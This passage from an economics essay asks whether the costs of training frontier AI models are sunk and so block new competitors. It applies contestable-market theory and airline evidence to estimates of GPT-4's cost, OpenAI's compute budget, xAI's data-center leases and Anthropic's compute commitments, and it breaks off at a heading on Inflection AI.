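# Are frontier AI training costs sunk, and do they keep new competitors out?

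## Why contestability depends on sunk costs

The theory of contestable markets holds that a company without rivals may still have to charge a competitive price if other companies could enter its market and leave again without losing money. The American economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the theory around 1980, when the United States was lifting its controls on air fares and economists were arguing over whether the only airline on a route still needed to be regulated.

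A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a newcomer has to pay for computing, data and researchers before it has anything to sell. In contestability theory, how much this protects the existing companies depends much less on the size of the bill than on how much of the money a newcomer would get back if it gave up.

### Hit-and-run entry

*Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) defines a contestable market as one where entry is free and exit costs nothing. Entry can be expensive and still count as free, provided that a newcomer can use the same production methods as the incumbent, customers consider its product just as good, and it can reasonably judge its prospects by the incumbent's prices before entry. Exit costs nothing if a departing firm can sell or reuse everything it bought, with no loss beyond ordinary wear.

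Suppose a service costs $100 million a year to run, plus $2 for each customer, and ten million people want it. One firm could cover its costs by charging each customer $12 a year. Two firms splitting the market equally would each have to charge $22, because both would pay the $100 million. Economists call this a natural monopoly because one firm can serve the whole market at a lower total cost than two.

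If the monopolist charges $15, it brings in $30 million more than its costs. An entrant can set up the same service, charge $14, take the customers and earn $20 million at an annual rate until the incumbent cuts its price. The entrant then sells its equipment and leaves, a strategy known as hit-and-run entry. Any price above $12 makes this profitable, so the monopolist has to charge $12 to prevent it. The monopolist also has to avoid waste, since an entrant with lower costs could undercut it.

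Baumol argued that if entry and exit are free, a long history without new entrants may be a sign that the incumbent is behaving well, and breaking it up would do harm. Many of his colleagues found this conclusion for antitrust policy startling. He offered perfect contestability as a benchmark that he did not think real markets met, though he believed that some industries came close. The theory adds most in the case of monopoly because, as Tye (1989) pointed out, ordinary competitive markets are contestable anyway.

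### What an entrant stands to lose

Contestability depends on whether a firm can recover its costs when it leaves the market. Baumol and Willig (1981), in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly*, distinguished fixed costs from sunk costs, which people often confuse. A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells, while a sunk cost is the part of an outlay that the firm cannot recover when it leaves. They argued that fixed costs are not a barrier to entry, however large they are, but that sunk costs are, because the incumbent has already spent that money and a newcomer would still have to risk it.

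A simple condition captures the difference. Let K be what the entrant spends before its first sale, and V the salvage value, which is what it gets on leaving by selling, leasing or reusing what it bought. Let π be its monthly operating profit, with interest counted among the running costs, and T the number of months before the incumbent cuts its price. Entry pays only if

πT > K − V

The left side is what the entrant earns before the profitable period ends, and the right side is its sunk cost. Stiglitz's *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (1987) makes essentially the same comparison, between the profit a firm makes while it dominates the market and the cost of entering minus whatever the firm recovers on exit.

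In another invented example, two entrants each spend $500 million on fixed costs and earn $20 million a month for six months while prices are high, or $120 million in all. The first resells its equipment for $450 million, so its sunk cost is $50 million and it makes a profit of $70 million. The second recovers only $100 million, so its sunk cost is $400 million and it loses $280 million. The first needed two and a half months of high prices to break even, and the second would have needed 20.

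The condition also gives a rough measure of the incumbent's power. If an entrant could expect to match the incumbent's profit, the incumbent can earn up to (K − V)/T a month without making entry worthwhile. That is about $8 million a month against a rival with the resalable equipment and about $67 million against the other rival. Contestability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends largely on the share of the cost that is sunk.

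A large K may still be hard to finance, but a high salvage value helps with this too, since a lender can seize and resell the assets its loan paid for.

### What happened in the airlines

Airlines were the theory's main example. Bailey and Panzar (1981), in *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation*, argued that many American routes were natural monopolies, mainly because large aircraft are cheaper per seat than small ones. At the start of 1980, 1,161 of the 1,686 nonstop routes they counted had only one carrier. This did not alarm them, because an airline can move an expensive aircraft to another route the next day, so very little of the aircraft's cost is sunk in any one route.

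Their early evidence partly supported the theory. Federal rules let small local service carriers charge well above the ceiling that applied to the large trunk airlines. On routes of more than 400 miles, where a trunk airline might plausibly enter, most local service carriers with a monopoly still priced near the trunk ceiling. On routes of 201 to 400 miles, which interested the trunk airlines less, three-quarters of them charged more than that, partly, the authors thought, because the official formula understated the cost of short flights. But where trunk airlines were the incumbents, prices changed when a new airline entered. Under perfect contestability, the threat of entry alone should already have had that effect.

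Airlines also had some costs that they could not recover by moving their aircraft to another route. They needed gates and ground staff, and incumbents with long leases could keep newcomers from getting gates. Bailey and Panzar found that airlines added 449 nonstop services in the year to July 1979, and that the carrier had to open a station at both ends for only nine of them. They read these figures as a sign of how easily an established airline can expand, but the figures also suggest that starting from nothing was much harder.

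Later studies gave the theory less support. If potential entry kept fares at cost, fares would not depend on how many airlines flew a route. Graham and colleagues (1983) tested this prediction on fares from late 1980 and early 1981 and found that the data did not support it. Hurdle, Johnson and colleagues (1989), in *Concentration, Potential Entry, And Performance*, assumed that airline markets fail the conditions for perfect contestability and examined how much potential entry matters in practice. Looking back over three decades, Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work . . . or Do They?*, report that fares stayed higher on concentrated routes and at airports that one carrier dominated. Forty-seven new airlines had joined the industry by 1984. Of the carriers that began interstate service in those years, seven were still flying in 1990.

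Threats did sometimes work. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025), the older airlines cut fares by 30 percent on average when the low-cost carrier Southwest entered a market or merely threatened to. This is good evidence that potential competition has force. It is poor evidence for perfect contestability, in which fares would have had no excess profit left to lose. (Southwest also had lower costs than its rivals, so not all of the 30 percent need have been excess profit.)

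The airline industry also shows that salvage value, V, is a forecast that is least reliable when an entrant most needs it. Aircraft have an active resale market, but Borenstein and Rose note that their value falls for every airline at once when demand for flying falls. An entrant that leaves because business is bad therefore has to sell while others are selling too.

### Can sunk costs be zero, and are incumbents ever slow?

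Martin Weitzman, in a 1983 comment on Baumol's address, doubted that a fixed cost can exist without a sunk one. He argued that if a firm can enter and leave a market without loss, it has no need to run a small, inefficient plant all year. It can run a full-sized plant for a week, store the output, sell the plant and supply customers from the stock. Small producers would then have unit costs as low as those of large ones, so there would be no natural monopoly for the threat of entry to discipline.

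Baumol, Panzar and Willig answered that this works only for goods that can be stored, and a seat on a flight can't be. Flying the plane costs nearly the same with ten passengers as with a hundred, so the cost is fixed for that flight, but the airline can use the plane on another route the next day. The reply seems right, but it supports the theory only for services whose capital can move, rather than for industry in general.

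In 1984 William Shepherd challenged the theory's assumption about T, the time an entrant has before the incumbent changes its price. Hit-and-run entry, as Baumol described it, requires the entrant to collect its gains within that time. But a monopolist will almost certainly notice an entrant big enough to take its whole market, and will cut its price at once. An entrant small enough to escape notice puts no pressure on the incumbent's price. Defenders of the theory replied with an argument that Bailey and Panzar trace to Harold Demsetz. A newcomer can compete *for* the market before entering it, by offering customers a lower price under contract. If they sign before it has spent much, the incumbent's later price cut comes too late, and T becomes the length of the contract. How far this helps depends on whether customers will commit to a supplier that has not yet built anything.

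Stiglitz showed that even a tiny sunk cost can stop the threat of entry from restraining an incumbent's price. In his model, two firms can make the same product at the same cost, and entering requires a small outlay that the entrant cannot recover. If both are in the market, they undercut each other until price equals the cost of one more unit. The entrant then makes no profit on its sales and loses what it spent to enter. Foreseeing this, it stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price. In the notation above, T is zero, so it cannot exceed any positive sunk cost.

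Incumbents may take time to cut prices after a rival enters, and Stiglitz also considered this case. With a delay, the threat of entry may push the price down, but only until the profit an entrant could earn during the delay no longer covers the sunk cost, so the price stays above the competitive level. If even the full monopoly profit over the delay would not cover the sunk cost, the threat has no effect on price. Stiglitz doubted that delays were long in practice, observing that air fares usually fell very quickly after a rival arrived and rose quickly after it left.

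In his analysis, a high salvage value also makes the incumbent more willing to exit, so entry may just replace one monopolist with another and leave customers paying much the same.

Baumol's defense that contestability is a benchmark still holds, but a regulator cannot use a benchmark alone to conclude that a particular monopolist is harmless. The regulator also needs actual figures for the sunk cost and the delay. Stiglitz thought the theory was particularly unsuited to industries where technology changes fast, because spending on research and development is mostly sunk.

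### When the entry bill grows with the market

So far we have taken K as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asked what happens when firms choose K. Technology sets some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. If the market doubles while that price stays the same, there is room for more firms. Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that they result from competition. Companies spend on advertising or research to make customers prefer their product, and a bigger market makes it worth spending more.

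Suppose an industry's yearly profit before research is $10 billion and each firm must spend $2 billion on research to keep up. The industry has room for five firms. If the profit grew to $100 billion and research still cost each firm $2 billion, as many as fifty firms could cover their costs, if prices held. But if the leaders respond to the growth by spending $20 billion each, and customers switch to the better product, there is again room for only five. This effect is weaker where many customers are content with a cheaper and slightly worse product.

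### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, study the market for foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training one requires heavy spending on computing power, data and skilled people, but answering another query costs little, so the average cost falls as use grows. The paper concludes that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, while competition behind the frontier should be intense. It also notes that a single producer would be cheapest, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates the expense. Vipra and Korinek want antitrust authorities to keep the market contestable, for example by watching for predatory pricing.

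Vipra and Korinek's account of costs is persuasive, but their step from those costs to a barrier is less so. They treat economies of scale as a barrier in themselves, because an entrant has to produce at scale to match the incumbent's costs. Bailey and Panzar denied that economies of scale were such a barrier for airlines. Having to start big makes K large, but it does not determine V.

Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) has the same gap. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, calls high fixed training costs the main barrier to entering the AI market and expects them to keep rising steeply. Its example is a computing system that Meta was reportedly building with 350,000 Nvidia processors at around $30,000 each, more than $10 billion in all. Yet Bruegel also rejects allocating scarce processors first come, first served, because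 the first buyer could take the whole supply and resell it. A processor that its owner can resell is, like an aircraft, not a wholly sunk cost.

By contrast, a developer cannot recover what it spends on researchers' salaries or on computing time for failed experiments. It can in principle sell the finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but they may be worth little once a rival has released something better. T is uncertain too. An incumbent can change its prices overnight, which suggests a short T, unless the entrant's customers have signed contracts or the incumbents cannot quickly match its model.

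So a natural monopoly in AI could be nearly harmless or thoroughly entrenched with the same training budget. If most of the money goes into assets that other firms will buy or rent, the threat of entry that Baumol described restrains the monopolist somewhat, even at enormous scale. The opposite claim, to be tested against actual companies, is that a frontier developer can't recover most of its spending if it leaves the market.

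## What GPT-4 and later models cost to develop

Outsiders have estimated the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, in more detail than that of most leading models. Newer models overtook it long ago, but the estimates show how much the total depends on which costs are counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware cost about $800 million and that the final training run, which produced the released model, cost about $40 million. Most of the paper's authors worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development.

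### Buying the hardware and using it up

The $800 million is the acquisition cost, which covers the chips, the servers that hold them and the network that connects them. The servers and network roughly double the cost of the chips alone. An Nvidia A100, a leading AI chip of the period, sold for $15,000 in 2020, and adding its share of the server and network brought that to about $31,000 by the paper's ratios.

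The $40 million is the amortized cost. A training run doesn't wear out the chips, and their owner can use them for another model afterward. They lose value anyway, because newer chips do more computing for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. In other words, each year divides it by 10^0.14, or about 1.38, which is a loss of about 28 percent. They charged the run only with the value that disappears while it lasts, using the approximation

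amortized cost ≈ value at the start × length of the run in years × 0.14 × ln 10

and then added the electricity. Suppose a cluster is worth $400 million when training starts and the run takes 95 days. The cluster loses about $34 million (the exact exponential formula gives $32 million).

GPT-4's amortized cost was far below its acquisition cost, partly because the training run used only a small part of the hardware's useful life. The method also counts depreciation from the date the chips became available, so the hardware had already lost value when the run began. By this rule, $800 million of equipment is worth about $420 million after two years.

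The acquisition cost measures the capital an entrant must raise if it buys its own hardware, and the amortized cost measures what the training run uses up. Neither is quite the sunk cost. An entrant that bought $800 million of new hardware, spent a year on experiments and training, and then gave up would have lost about $220 million of the hardware's value. It could recover the other $580 million if buyers paid what the formula implies. That is a big assumption, because the formula's 28 percent yearly loss is based on the improvement in chips' performance per dollar, not on resale prices. Uncertainty about that improvement alone puts the yearly loss anywhere between 21 and 34 percent.

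An entrant can also rent hardware from a cloud provider. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice their amortized estimates. At that ratio, GPT-4's training run would cost $80 million. An entrant that rents doesn't have to raise $800 million to buy the hardware, but it can't recover any of the $80 million. In the previous section's notation, K is much smaller and V is zero.

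All these estimates are rough. The authors consider their acquisition costs accurate to within a factor of two for models trained on ordinary commercial chips, and their amortized costs to within a factor of three or four. They could check their method against a developer's own records in one case, Meta's OPT-175B, a replication of OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the amortized method gave $700,000 and the rental method $1.5 million. The $40 million for GPT-4 may therefore be too low, but three times that amount would still be far below $800 million.

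### Staff and experiments

The $40 million excludes the cost of researchers and of experiments before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and development staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The 49 percent figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high, because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much each of the 941 listed contributors had worked on the model.

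All of the staff cost is sunk, but much of it is paid in equity. Excluding equity, staff's portion of the development cost falls to between 19 and 33 percent. A newcomer that pays its staff partly in equity needs to raise less cash, and its employees bear some of the loss if it fails.

Developers also use computing power for trial runs, failed attempts and tests. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence behind this range was thin. OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and the team that built BLOOM, an open model, used about 63 percent of its compute on smaller versions. For GPT-4, counting this additional compute raised the amortized hardware cost to about $90 million.

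Compute still cost more than staff in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it made up 57 to 70 percent of all spending at Anthropic and two smaller developers (cited in the blog Awesome Capital, 2026). These figures include the cost of serving customers.

### Why each improvement costs a multiple of the last

Training budgets have grown so fast largely because of scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the compute used in training. Jared Kaplan and colleagues described them for language models in 2020. In the simplest form, the error depends on the training compute C as

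error = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Under this formula, multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduces the error by the same percentage.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten times the compute cuts the error by 10 percent. If a $10 million run gives an error of 100, then $100 million gives 90, $1 billion gives 81 and $10 billion gives about 73. The first 10 percent cut costs an extra $90 million, and the third costs an extra $9 billion.

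To match the leader with the same methods, an entrant has to pay for the most expensive step. A model one step behind costs a tenth as much. These costs resemble Sutton's endogenous sunk costs, which rise because the leaders keep outspending each other.

Prediction error is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, though, because it measures only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and developers reward success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the two stages using data from Anthropic, where Kaplan is now chief science officer. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model had almost the same prediction error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic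 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A developer can therefore improve a model considerably without paying for the next step on the scaling curve, although reinforcement learning also uses compute.

### Pricing a training run

Anyone who knows how much arithmetic a run took can estimate what it would cost to rent the chips. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

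cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The division gives chip-hours.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 80 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 35 percent utilization. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, has the same peak speed. The run would last 67 days on 50,000 chips and cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour.

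Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for the first stage of training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million. Their utilization range is for the H800, so a developer with H100s should be nearer the top of it. Reinforcement learning uses the chips much less efficiently (Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization), so each FLOP costs more.

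### Has the billion-dollar run arrived?

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Over those nearly four years, growth at the low end of the interval would give about $560 million, and growth at the high end about $2.3 billion.

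With a few weeks to go, no publicly known training run has cost $1 billion. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, and it gets the same cost whether it uses rental prices or adds up depreciation and electricity. The formula above would give $800 million, assuming 35 percent utilization and $2 per H100-hour. For Epoch's lower figure to be right, utilization would have to be about 57 percent, which seems high, but xAI's public statements are too vague to confirm or rule it out.

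Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, above the trend's estimate of about $310 million for July 2025. The highest known training cost has barely risen since. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI (2026) now estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. If the record had grown at that rate since GPT-4, it would now exceed $4 billion.

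Developers publish little about their largest runs, so the record may be out of date. But Kaplan's post suggests that a leading model does not always need a record-breaking run. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably fewer. At the prices above, each of those models would have cost less than about $160 million, a sixth of the projected $1 billion. Radar Digital reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less compute for the same result. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. Some of these models may therefore have cost more than the formula suggests.

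Kaplan wrote "most", and the exceptions may be the models that matter most to an entrant. In a comment on the same post, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic could still have used more compute for its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. His working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $480 million by the formula. He guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about $2.4 billion, for the larger model he expects Anthropic to start training in January 2027. Both figures are guesses, and Kaplan's statement had just led Nesov to halve his estimate of the compute used for the Opus 4 models. If his guesses are roughly right, the billion-dollar run is about a year late, and a frontier run in 2026 cost about as much as Grok 4's.

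The capital needed to own the hardware has grown much faster. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center, about the size of the largest now running, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Such a data center serves many purposes besides a single training run, so this figure is only roughly comparable to GPT-4's $800 million.

### OpenAI's compute budget in 2024

Final training runs are a small part of what a frontier developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but that only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and unreleased models.

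Epoch AI derived the $5 billion from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. The documents dated from September, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

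The $500 million is Epoch's own estimate, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A run on 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $400 million. Even with every assumption at its highest, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D budget. The main finding therefore holds even if the estimate is far off. Final runs were also a minority of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

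OpenAI's R&D compute thus cost about ten times as much as its final runs, compared with the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues had assumed. The two ratios are not quite comparable. OpenAI's budget includes research for future models, and experiments use chips less fully than a final run does, so the ratio would be lower in FLOP than in dollars. Still, an entrant that budgeted only for the final run, or even for four times as much, would have badly underestimated OpenAI's spending.

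Budgets have grown greatly since then. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, including the cost of serving customers, according to Epoch AI. Most of Anthropic's compute also went to R&D in the first half of the year (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

OpenAI owned hardly any AI hardware in 2024 and used Microsoft's data centers, so it had few if any chips to sell at the end of the year. A final training run produces weights that a company can sell or license, but an experiment leaves only a small trial model of little value and the knowledge that a method works or, more often, doesn't. That knowledge is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without hearing it, and after hearing it no longer needs to pay. Employees also carry much of it in their heads and can take it to another company.

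Suppose an entrant had to match OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute, could recover none of it on leaving, and had six months before the incumbents responded. By the condition in the previous section, it would need an operating profit of more than $830 million a month to break even. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, or roughly $310 million a month.

An entrant may not have to spend as much on experiments, because it can learn from what others found. Denain and Wu note that ideas spread through publications and rumors, and that competitors can train on a leading model's output or study its behavior. They add that competitors can work out where to look just from learning that something is possible. This lowers K for the next entrant and also reduces what the company that paid for the experiments could get for the results.

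## What can be recovered: xAI's data center, Anthropic's contracts and Inflection AI

A developer that gives up on frontier AI still has its chips, its unexpired contracts, a team, a model and the data it trained on. The chips are the easiest to recover money from, because other developers can run models on them. The best evidence of what they are worth comes from xAI, which leased much of its hardware to a competitor.

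### xAI's chips

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it released its first model, Grok, that November. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI turned an existing factory into a data center, Colossus 1, and had the first chips running in 122 days, compared with SpaceX's estimate of about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, made capital investments of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

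In May 2026 SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. The site, in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 220,000 Nvidia AI chips (GPUs), according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* puts its power at more than 300 megawatts.

The rent is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That figure, from SpaceX, covers about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and a newer site, Colossus II, where Anthropic soon added capacity. Colossus 1 has roughly two-thirds of the GPUs, so its share would be about $850 million a month, or less if its older chips rent for less. Anthropic would pay nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

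Accounts of the notice period differ because SpaceX changed its description. In the original prospectus of May 20, which Willison (2026) quotes, either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. According to the June 1 amendment, this right begins only after the first three months. When it signed, SpaceX could therefore count on about six months' rent, at most $7.5 billion. After the first three months, it could count on only three months' rent, or $3.75 billion.

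Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX could recoup its investment from the rent in under a month, based on a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt in an earlier draft of the prospectus. That figure is for Colossus II, and it almost certainly leaves out the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a complete AI data center costs $38 million per megawatt, 14 times as much.

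As a rough estimate, 325,000 GPUs would cost about $19.5 billion at $30,000 per chip, the price in Bruegel's example, with the total doubled to cover servers and networking. That equals 16 months of Anthropic's rent, not counting electricity and upkeep. If Anthropic stays for the full three years, SpaceX will get back more than twice what the hardware cost. If Anthropic had left at the first opportunity, SpaceX would have recovered less than 40 percent and needed another tenant.

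The Robonomics newsletter article *SpaceX* quotes a June agreement under which Google, SpaceX's second tenant, pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 through June 2029. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. Google's rent is about $11.50 per GPU-hour and Anthropic's is about $5.30, perhaps because Google gets newer chips. Both are far above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for the older H800.

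A data center can't move, but a new tenant can use it over a network from anywhere, which has much the same effect as moving an airline's aircraft to a new market. The building and its power connections also keep their value as long as someone wants to compute there.

### Would the chips fetch as much in a real exit?

xAI did not leave the market. It moved its training to Colossus II, where it was training Grok 5 at the time of the filing, and rented out what The Deep Dive quotes SpaceX as calling "unused compute capacity." The arrangement also lets SpaceX take capacity back for its own use. A company in that position can wait for a good offer, while one that is running out of money may have to take the first.

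Colossus 1 may also have been easier to give up than most clusters. It mixes H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, which makes it less suitable for a single large training run because chips working in step have to wait for the slowest. Anthropic uses the capacity mainly for inference, where the mix matters less. A cluster that has become second-rate for training can still serve users, which helps salvage value in general. But the lease is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for a cluster to train on.

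The more serious limit is that computing power was scarce in 2026. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) explains why this matters. The buyers who can make the best use of a specialized asset are usually other firms in the same industry. When a downturn forces one of these firms to sell, the others are often short of money too, and the asset goes to an outsider who has less use for it and pays less. Antitrust law can have the same effect by stopping the strongest firm from buying. Todd Pulvino later found that airlines short of cash got lower prices for their used aircraft than healthier rivals did.

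In an invented example, another AI developer would pay $10 billion for an entrant's cluster in good times, but in a slump only outsiders would buy it, for $4 billion. With a one-in-five chance of a slump, the average price is $8.8 billion. But the entrant is much more likely to leave during a slump. If it always leaves in a slump and otherwise leaves one time in eight, two-thirds of its exits happen in slumps. The average price when it leaves is then $6 billion, so its expected sunk cost is $2.8 billion higher than an estimate based on the $8.8 billion average.

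Both of SpaceX's tenants are frontier developers that can leave at short notice. If demand for AI fell sharply, they might give up the space just as other owners were looking for tenants. The Colossus lease is therefore strong evidence that one developer can recover its hardware spending while the rest of the industry is growing, but weak evidence about whether several could do so if they failed together.

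The airline comparison misses another effect of leasing to a competitor. The capacity an entrant gives up may go to the incumbent that the entrant was supposed to keep in check. The lease then protects the entrant's investors but leaves customers with one fewer developer and a larger incumbent.

### Anthropic's contracts

An entrant that rents computing power doesn't have to buy chips, but the cost of a long rental contract can be as sunk as the cost of a purchase. Suppose a developer rents computing power for $100 million a month and decides to leave after a year. If the contract requires 90 days' notice, it owes another $300 million. If the contract runs for five years, it still owes $4.8 billion, and subletting the capacity for the remaining four years at 60 percent of the contract price would reduce its loss to about $1.9 billion.

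Anthropic can leave its SpaceX agreements for three months' rent. But it must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). These payments come due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

In early November 2026, Anthropic put its total future commitments, mostly for computing, at $895.4 billion. An amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). By comparison, its compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of the year were about $9 billion, based on Zinner's report in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) that they equaled 55 percent of revenue.

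Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as obtaining financing. That leaves about $680 billion. Of the $69.8 billion due within 12 months, only $4.3 billion is subject to such rights or conditions, and the remaining $65.5 billion is close to a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

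AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) sorts the contracts differently, marking $441.7 billion of Anthropic's as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can still leave the non-cancelable deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it can drop some Microsoft capacity that never arrives. These clauses protect Anthropic against a supplier's failure but not against a loss of its own customers.

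Anthropic could also try to pass unused capacity on to someone else. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published, so it is unclear how much it could recover this way. Even if the agreements fully allowed subletting, Anthropic would probably be looking for tenants in the kind of slump that Shleifer and Vishny described.

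Anthropic signs such contracts because it has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025. He said the company loses customers to competitors if it arranges too little and may be unable to pay if it arranges too much. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Short-term contracts are also expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on short-term computing contracts and on accounting charges that required no immediate cash. An entrant can make its costs less sunk by renting for short periods, but it then pays more for each hour and earns less while it is in the market.

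Suppliers sometimes finance part of the cost. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. This reduces the cash Anthropic needs now, but not what it owes. Interest is normally 9 percent a year, added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion if it stayed unpaid for five years.

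A company's owners usually can't lose more than they put in, so if a developer went bankrupt, its suppliers would bear much of the loss on unexpired contracts. Suppliers may accept a large promise from Anthropic, which has $17 billion of quarterly revenue, but they have good reason to ask an unproven newcomer for payment in advance or a guarantee from a richer company.

### Customers can leave more easily

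Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. Business customers who pay by usage supplied $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that contracts often let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a twentieth of the minimum it owes the three cloud companies.

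Few customers have to wait for a contract to expire before they can switch, which helps an entrant win them. The entrant can also easily lose them again when the incumbent cuts its price. Anthropic is trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. If many accept, fewer customers will be free to switch to an entrant.

The incumbent's commitments may also discourage entry. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that a firm can deter rivals by paying for capacity in advance, because it will then compete harder to keep that capacity in use. Anthropic owes its minimum payments even if the chips go unused. This makes it vulnerable in a slump, but it also means that Anthropic would rather keep a customer at any price above the small remaining cost of serving them than lose them. An entrant should therefore expect Anthropic to cut prices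 quickly, which means a short T in the entry condition.

### Inflection AI's team and model

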